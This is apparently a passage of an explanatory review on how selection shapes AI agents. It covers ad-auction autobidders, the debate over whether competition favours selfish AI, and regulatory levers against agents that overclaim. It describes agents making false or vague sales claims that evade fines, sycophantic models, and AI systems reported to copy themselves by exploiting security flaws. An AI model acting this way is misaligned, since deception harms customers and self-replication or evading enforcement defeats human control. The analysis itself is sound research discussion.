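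Some bidders adapted much faster than others. On the websites that switched in 2017, the price that Xandr's own bidding software paid rose by 39%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. The price that other bidders paid rose by 84% and stayed high for two months. Xandr's software also had the smaller increase in two of the later switches, but not in April 2020, when it bought only a small share of the ads. The software seems to have protected advertisers from overpaying, possibly because Xandr had coordinated the switch and was better prepared.

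How shading spread is less clear. A bidding company could have changed its formula for all its clients at once, or advertisers could have moved to companies that shaded better. Only the second would be selection among existing designs. Larger bidders did not consistently adapt faster than smaller ones, so size alone doesn't explain who adapted first.

### Why learning programs settle on low bids

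First-price auctions can also lead programs to bid much less than they would under competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs compete for an item worth 1 to both of them. The programs kept no record of each other's past bids, so they couldn't learn to punish a high one. In theory, each should bid just under 1 in both first-price and second-price auctions. After a million auctions, they did so in the second-price auctions, but their average bid in the first-price auctions was 0.24.

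The difference comes from what happens after one program outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. In a first-price auction, a program that raises its bid to 0.25 always wins and earns 0.75. If it bids 0.80, it also wins but earns only 0.20, so it learns to outbid the other by a single step. The losing program then tries other bids, and when the two bids match again, they are likely to be low.

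In a second-price auction, if the losing program bids 0.20, the winner pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.80. The winner gains nothing by keeping its bid low, so the other program may have to bid much more to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations and found this was the main one.

Telling each program the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions competitive. Suppose both programs have moved from 0.30 to 0.40. If each program updates only the value of the bid it made, its stored value for 0.30 is still higher, and both may drift back. If the exchange also reveals the lowest bid that would have won, each program can calculate that 0.30 would now lose every time. The value it assigns to 0.30 then drops sharply, and bids keep rising. Google started giving bidders this information when it switched to first-price auctions.

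This restraint resembles that of the trading programs with biased learning, which also held back without any threat of punishment. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) likewise attributes such low bids to statistical errors in Q-learning. A firm could profit by installing a program that always bid slightly more than the other program, so selection would probably weaken the restraint. In the Xandr data, prices generally fell back to about their second-price level, with no clear sign of a later collapse. *PlatformBid* (2026), a test environment for autobidders, still sets a minimum price to prevent simulated advertisers from colluding on low bids.

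### Rivals that share an agency

Advertisers can also pay less by letting the same agency bid for them. Suppose three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $1 in a second-price auction. The winner would normally pay $3. If the two highest bidders use the same agency, it can hold back the $3 bid, and the winner pays only $1.

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) examines nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Agencies were involved in about three quarters of the ad sales in the data, and most belonged to one of seven networks. When a network bought an agency, it often ended up bidding on behalf of more advertisers that competed with one another. The paper uses 21 such takeovers to estimate the effect on Google, assuming that networks did not choose which agencies to buy because of expected prices for particular keywords.

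In the affected markets, the takeovers raised concentration by 245 points on average, on a standard index that runs to 10,000. A merger between agencies with 10% and 12% of a market would have about the same effect. Decarolis and Rovigatti estimate that an increase of this size lowered Google's revenue by 11.3%. They attribute the fall to cheaper clicks, but their separate estimate for the price per click implies a drop of only about 3%. The estimated effects on the number of keywords and searches were too uncertain to account for the rest.

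Agencies also seem to have divided the market between their clients. After a takeover, advertisers became less likely to bid on searches for a rival's brand name. The advertisers did not need to agree on this, because one network could decide for all of them. Decarolis and Rovigatti consider this arrangement legal in most cases, since the network acts independently of its clients.

These results are the closest real evidence for the worry that a shared vendor could coordinate the prices of competing firms, although here the firms are buyers. The practice spread when networks bought agencies, and most clients stayed even if they now shared a network with a rival. Some of the savings may have gone to the agencies, whose fees were around 17% of what advertisers spent.

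Google has since raised its minimum prices, reduced the number of ads on its results pages and promoted its own bidding tools. Decarolis told the American Economic Association that supplying such tools directly to advertisers could help platforms keep their monopoly power.

### Selling to a program that learns

A seller can also exploit the way an autobidder learns. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing a single buyer who uses a mean-based program, which nearly always chooses the option with the best total record.

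Suppose the seller offers one ad in each of 1,200 rounds. The ad is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, in random order. The program keeps a separate record for each of these values. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $1 a round on average, or $1,200 in total.

The seller can do better by giving the ads away for the first 600 rounds and then charging $4. When an ad is worth $4, the program then breaks even on each purchase and keeps buying. When an ad is worth $2, the program loses $2 on each purchase but keeps buying until the end because the free ads built up such a good record. When an ad is worth $1, it loses $3 on each purchase and stops about 200 rounds after the price rises. The seller earns $800 in those 200 rounds and another $800 in the last 400, or $1,600 in all.

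Braverman and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of this scheme can take almost the whole value of the ads, $2,400 here. These schemes work only if the program sometimes bids more than an ad is worth. If it never does, the seller can still earn $1,400 by lowering the minimum price over time. A $2 bid wins from the start, while a $1 bid wins only after the first 400 rounds. When an ad is worth $4, the program keeps bidding $2 to the end because that bid has the better record.

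A safer program would also check whether it would have done better by bidding as it does for less valuable ads. Once it had stopped buying ads worth $1, this check would lead it to stop buying ads worth $2 too. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can earn no more from such a program than by charging the best fixed price.

There is some evidence that real advertisers could be vulnerable. Braverman and colleagues cite a study in which most bidders on Bing behaved as if they used no-regret learning. Search engines also rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so an advertiser would struggle to tell whether a seller was using such a scheme. But Braverman and colleagues don't show that any seller has used one.

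### Giving your own bidder the wrong value

Advertisers may also gain by misleading their own autobidders. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), each advertiser tells a learning program what an ad is worth, and the programs then bid against each other repeatedly. Advertisers can gain by giving a false value in second-price auctions, but giving the true value is always best in first-price auctions. The opposite is true when people bid for themselves.

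An advertiser can gain by giving its bidding program a false value, because this changes what the rival's program learns. Suppose an ad is worth $10 to each of two advertisers, but one enters a value of $20. Its program may learn to bid more than $10 and win every second-price auction. The rival's program then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it may not learn to bid $10, and many of its bids may stay well below that. Since the winner pays the losing bid, the first advertiser pays less than $10 on average.

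Kolumbus and Nisan analyze a similar effect between two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. In a version with round numbers, the price starts at $240 and falls by $1 for each unit the firms produce, and each unit actually costs $120 to make.

| Cost the firms report to their agents | Units (first, second) | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report $120 | 40, 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
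| First reports $90, second $120 | 60, 30 | $1,800 | $900 |
| Both report $96 | 48, 48 | $1,152 | $1,152 |

The first firm's agent produces too much because it has the wrong cost, and its rival's agent cuts back in response. A competitor that saw the profits of $1,800 and $900 would have reason to misreport too. If each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report $96 and earn less than if they had told their agents the truth.

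The agents in this example behave aggressively even though they are told to maximise profit, so inspecting only their code would not reveal the cause. It may also be risky for an advertiser to share its true value with an autobidder that the platform owns, because that value is the most the platform could charge.

### How much depended on the auction rules?

Auction rules explain most of the spread of shading, or bidding below full value. Bidding full value made sense in an honest second-price auction but left no profit in a first-price one, so advertisers had to change how they bid even if nothing else in their market changed. This makes shading the clearest case in advertising of a less exploitable way of bidding becoming common, although the spread took weeks or months and software updates may have contributed more to it than copying did.

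The rules matter less for coordination by agencies. An agency has a reason to hold back a client's bid only if it also represents one of the client's competitors, which depends on who owns the agencies. But the auction format can make its effect much larger. In a numerical example by Decarolis and Rovigatti, a merger that raises concentration by only 33 points lowers the platform's revenue by 18%, because the other advertisers also reduce their bids.

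Target-return bidding has also spread widely, but nobody has measured how much aggression has come with it. The evidence for learned low bids, exploitation of learning programs and false reports to autobidders comes from theory and simulation. In all three cases, changing the price rule, the feedback or the learning method can remove the advantage. An advertiser can choose the learning method, but the seller usually controls the other two.

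## Can firms, customers and regulators change which agents win?

Changing the auction rules changed which ad bidders profited, and batch auctions might do the same for trading programs. In both cases, somebody controls the rules of the market. Researchers disagree about how far people can steer AI agents in general, and much of the disagreement goes back to a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

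*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out and answers Hendrycks's argument that selection will favour selfish AI. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, and that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where a favour is likely to be returned, and he doubts that advanced AI would have either reason to help people. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and hungry for power. For instance, an agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught.

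Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, and many breeds are meek because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI meets that test because companies decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Which traits spread depends on what the people in control want, so domestication doesn't make AI safe. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality.

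Boudry and Friederich don't think competition has to change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators demand it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators can list every way a reactor might fail but can't do the same for a general-purpose AI, and that developers don't fully understand how their systems work. They answer that breeders didn't understand genes either. But those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

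### What does the deployer measure?

Breeders get the traits they select for, and one who wants docile dogs can watch how each puppy behaves around people. A deployer usually looks at profit, and so selects for anything that raises it. In the coffee-machine example, the agents were fully domesticated, because shop owners controlled every copy of the overconfident prompt, but most of them still ended up making a promise that nobody had checked.

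Deployers can measure more than profit. Suppose an owner tries three agents for a month each and pays somebody to read the transcripts.

| Agent | Profit | False claims | Profit minus $50 per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 30 | $8,500 |
| B | $9,500 | 5 | $9,250 |
| C | $8,000 | 1 | $7,950 |

An owner who looked only at profit would keep A. Any deduction between $20 and $375 per false claim makes B the best choice, so the owner doesn't need an accurate estimate of what a false claim costs in the long run.

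Foresight helps when the harm eventually reaches the deployer. In the earlier example of delayed detection, a shop that overclaims earns 2,000 a month more than an honest one for six months and 1,000 a month less after that. Its lead peaks at 12,000 and is gone after 18 months, so an owner who foresees this and stays honest comes out ahead. But the honest shop may not last that long if the other spends the 12,000 on a price war, or if lenders compare the two every quarter.

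A firm's foresight makes no difference when the harm falls on somebody else. A company that sells shopping agents by subscription, for instance, can know exactly how much its users overpay and still leave out the guard.

Customers also influence which agents spread, and they may reward flattery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have no reason to seek domination, because people select them for usefulness, and that the danger is sycophancy. An agent that always agrees with a user can make unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions more extreme. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew fits this account better than it fits Hendrycks's. Selecting for docility also doesn't guarantee honesty, because a sales agent can be docile towards its deployer and still mislead customers.

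People can also favour some agents by helping them recover from failures. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models when such help would lead selection to favour AI that benefits people. The help gives agents an advantage by protecting them against shocks that hit many systems at once. Suppose selfish agents multiply by 1.2 in each of nine ordinary periods and helpful ones by 1.1, and then a crash destroys 90% of both. If people restore only the helpful agents, the helpful agents finish at 2.4 times their original number and the selfish ones at about half of theirs. If people can't tell them apart and restore both, the selfish agents finish ahead, at 5.2 times. The paper's own model also requires people to identify which AI to help with a minimum accuracy. Below that accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, even when AI systems cannot restore themselves.

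### Is AI escaping its breeders?

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. They warned that AI could soon reach the ecosystem stage. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, reports their main recommendation as "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction.

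Boudry answered critics of the breeding analogy in a letter to the journal and at greater length in an essay. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes several of their objections. One is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't make the animals harder to control, whereas firms select AI for intelligence. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass human players and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only play chess, so it's weak evidence about agents that spend money and write to customers.

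Another objection is that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry replies that all of them are still breeders, even if some have bad intentions, and that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that one type will take over. This argument works better for dogs than for markets, because two hundred shop owners who compare profits all want the same thing.

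In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that people will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their visible behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but if a thousand shops each use the agent for 100 conversations a day, we would expect one failure every day. Müller and colleagues also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. Given the stakes, they wanted regulation before the evidence was conclusive.

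Boudry responded in another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that breeders had always selected on visible traits, and that rejecting a technology as a precaution can do harm, as he thinks opposition to nuclear power did. He also holds that a language model's deception is only apparent, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. But in a market where deployers copy the agents that earn the most, it does depend on that, because a false claim that wins a sale can lead to more copies of the agent, whether or not the model has interests of its own.

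Both sides agree that self-replicating AI in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators would need measurable criteria for deciding when a system is evolvable enough to justify such controls. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers an intermediate case, in which AIs design their own successors but people still allocate the computing power. Overclaiming can spread without self-replication or self-design, even when people approve every copy.

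### Machines that make more machines

Prices might restrain AI even if deployers lack foresight. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy in which firms buy machines that produce both goods for people and more machines. Each machine's software determines how many copies it makes before it starts producing goods. The firm decides only how much electricity the machine gets.

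Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, H machines produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output in total, and every machine wears out after one period. Replacing a machine takes one unit of output.

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines that each make one copy and one unit of goods. Suppose a software error produces a few machines that each make 1.1 copies but only 0.9 units of goods.

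If buyers can read the software, the price of the faulty machines and their copies can fall to zero. Running one would then earn a firm 0.9 from the goods but cost 1 in electricity, so firms leave them switched off and the design disappears. If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The faulty design then grows by 10% a period while the others only replace themselves. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome in this case is the last row, where machines produce only more machines.

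In the intermediate case, buyers see an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the measure can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, with errors becoming steadily rarer as they approach that limit. Buyers scrap any copies whose parent has a reading above 1.2, because no normal machine could produce such a high reading.

| Copies made per machine | Chance of a reading above 1.2 | Growth per period |
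|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.1% | +0.9% |
| 1.05 | 3.1% | +1.7% |
| 1.10 | 12.5% | −3.8% |

The design that makes the most extra copies dies out, but designs that make only a few spread. Halving the number of extra copies halves a design's advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter, so some small deviation always brings a net gain. A more accurate measure would make the advantageous deviations smaller but never eliminate them. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, self-promoting machines destabilize every efficient outcome, and the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume.

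Ely and Szentes's strongest assumption is that a machine installs its own software on every machine it makes and that nobody can replace that software. If firms could wipe new machines and install a version they had checked, a machine's habits would no longer pass to the machines it makes. Today, most deployers choose an agent's software themselves. The model fits better where AI helps train other AI, an example they give, and it might also fit an agent that recommends its vendor's other products.

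The result also depends on large measurement errors being rare. If every error up to 0.2 were equally likely, buyers would have a 2.5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and the number of machines with its design would fall by 1.5% a period. The market could then contain small deviations by scrapping everything above the limit.

The proof doesn't cover how fast a design spreads. A design that starts as one machine in a million and grows by 1.7% a period takes about 540 periods to reach 1% of all machines, which may give people time to change the rules.

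### What each lever changes

Liability, verification, reputation, disclosure and limits on copying each change a different part of the selection process.

The overclaiming agent from the section on honesty gained 20 per sale. Customers detected 10% of its false claims, and each detection cost the shop 150, so the net gain averaged 5 per sale.

| Lever | What it changes | Effect on the overclaiming agent |
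|---|---|---|
| Liability and fines | The design's profit | It stops paying if each detected claim costs at least another 50 |
| Verification | The chance of detection | It stops paying if detection rises above about 13% |
| Portable reputation | The delay before the penalty | New users of the design no longer get several good months |
| Disclosure of rivals' results | The reference group | Owners can see how the design has done elsewhere |
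| Limits on copying | Heredity | Each copy inherits less of the tendency to overclaim |

No one seems to have measured how these levers affect AI agents in real markets, so the evidence comes from simulations, experiments with people and other industries.

Fines don't work when the firm can't pay them. A shop with 5,000 in the bank that owes 12,000 in fines loses only 5,000, and one that has already closed loses nothing. A deposit avoids this problem because the firm pays in advance. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, a guarantee of this kind reduced counterfeit sales.

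Buyers who pay for verification tend to stop once it has made false claims rare. Suppose a check costs a buyer 1 and saves 25 whenever it exposes a false claim. Checking then saves money only while more than 4% of sellers overclaim. Below that share, buyers stop checking and overclaiming becomes profitable again, as in the cycle of trusting agents, cheats and checkers. A regulator that keeps checking at a fixed rate can push the share lower, but it has to defend a budget that seems wasted whenever the policy is working. Verification also fails if the checker runs on the same model as the agent and shares its blind spots.

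Reputation is portable if it follows a firm to a new name or platform. It could also follow an agent's design, such as its prompt, from one shop to another. If ratings belong only to individual shops, every shop that adopts a prompt that makes its agent overclaim starts with a clean record, and its early profits attract more copiers. If buyers could see complaints about the same prompt at other shops, a late adopter would lose customers from the start. Sharing complaints this way fails if a few edits are enough to make a prompt count as new. Honest shops could also lose customers because they use the same model as a dishonest one.

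Publishing rankings of direct rivals can make firms more aggressive, and publishing rankings of top earners can spread risky designs. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing each design's average results across many markets, including those of failed firms. In markets with two sellers, however, this might help firms reach collusion, as in Dixon's model.

Limits on copying slow the spread of good designs as well as bad ones. In the example with four sales agents, exact copying raised average overclaiming from 25% to 32.5%. If copies inherited only half of what set their originals apart from the average, the average would rise to 28.75%. But if the market rewarded honesty, honesty would also spread more slowly. Limits on copying between firms also don't stop a vendor from installing one agent in a thousand shops, or an investor from expanding the firm with the most profitable agent.

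### Selection between marketplaces

Regulators can also change how whole groups of firms compete. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to organisations that contain both people and AI agents. It divides the change in average performance into selection between groups and selection within them, with separate terms for people, AI agents and the links between the two. Institutions' rules affect the balance between these parts.

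Suppose two marketplaces have the same number of sellers, and 80% of sellers are honest in one and 20% in the other. Cheating pays within each marketplace, so the honest shares fall to 77% and 17%. But customers prefer the more honest marketplace, and its share of all sellers grows from 50% to 60%. The overall honest share rises from 50% to 53%, even though it fell in both marketplaces. If the more honest marketplace had grown only to 54%, the overall share would have fallen slightly.

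A rule that makes it easier for customers to switch marketplaces, or that holds a marketplace liable for its sellers' false claims, could make honesty more common without changing what any single seller gains by lying. Such a rule fails if customers can't tell which marketplace is more honest, or if a less honest one attracts them with lower prices.

### Designs that get around the rules

Enforcement also selects for designs that evade it. In a passage that Boudry quotes with approval, Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of evolving AI with antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Fines can likewise favour agents that evade them.

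Suppose the overclaiming agent loses 150 whenever somebody detects a false claim, and a regulator adds a fine of 60. The agent now earns 1 less per sale, on average, than an honest one. But another agent makes vaguer claims, such as "built to last", which gain only 12 per sale and are detected only 4% of the time. Even with the fine, it averages 3.60 more per sale than the honest agent. Firms drop the first agent and copy the second, and complaints fall by more than half even if customers still buy machines that soon break. The fine would have to reach 150 before the vague claims stopped being profitable, so a regulator that bases the fine on the false claims it catches most often will set it too low.
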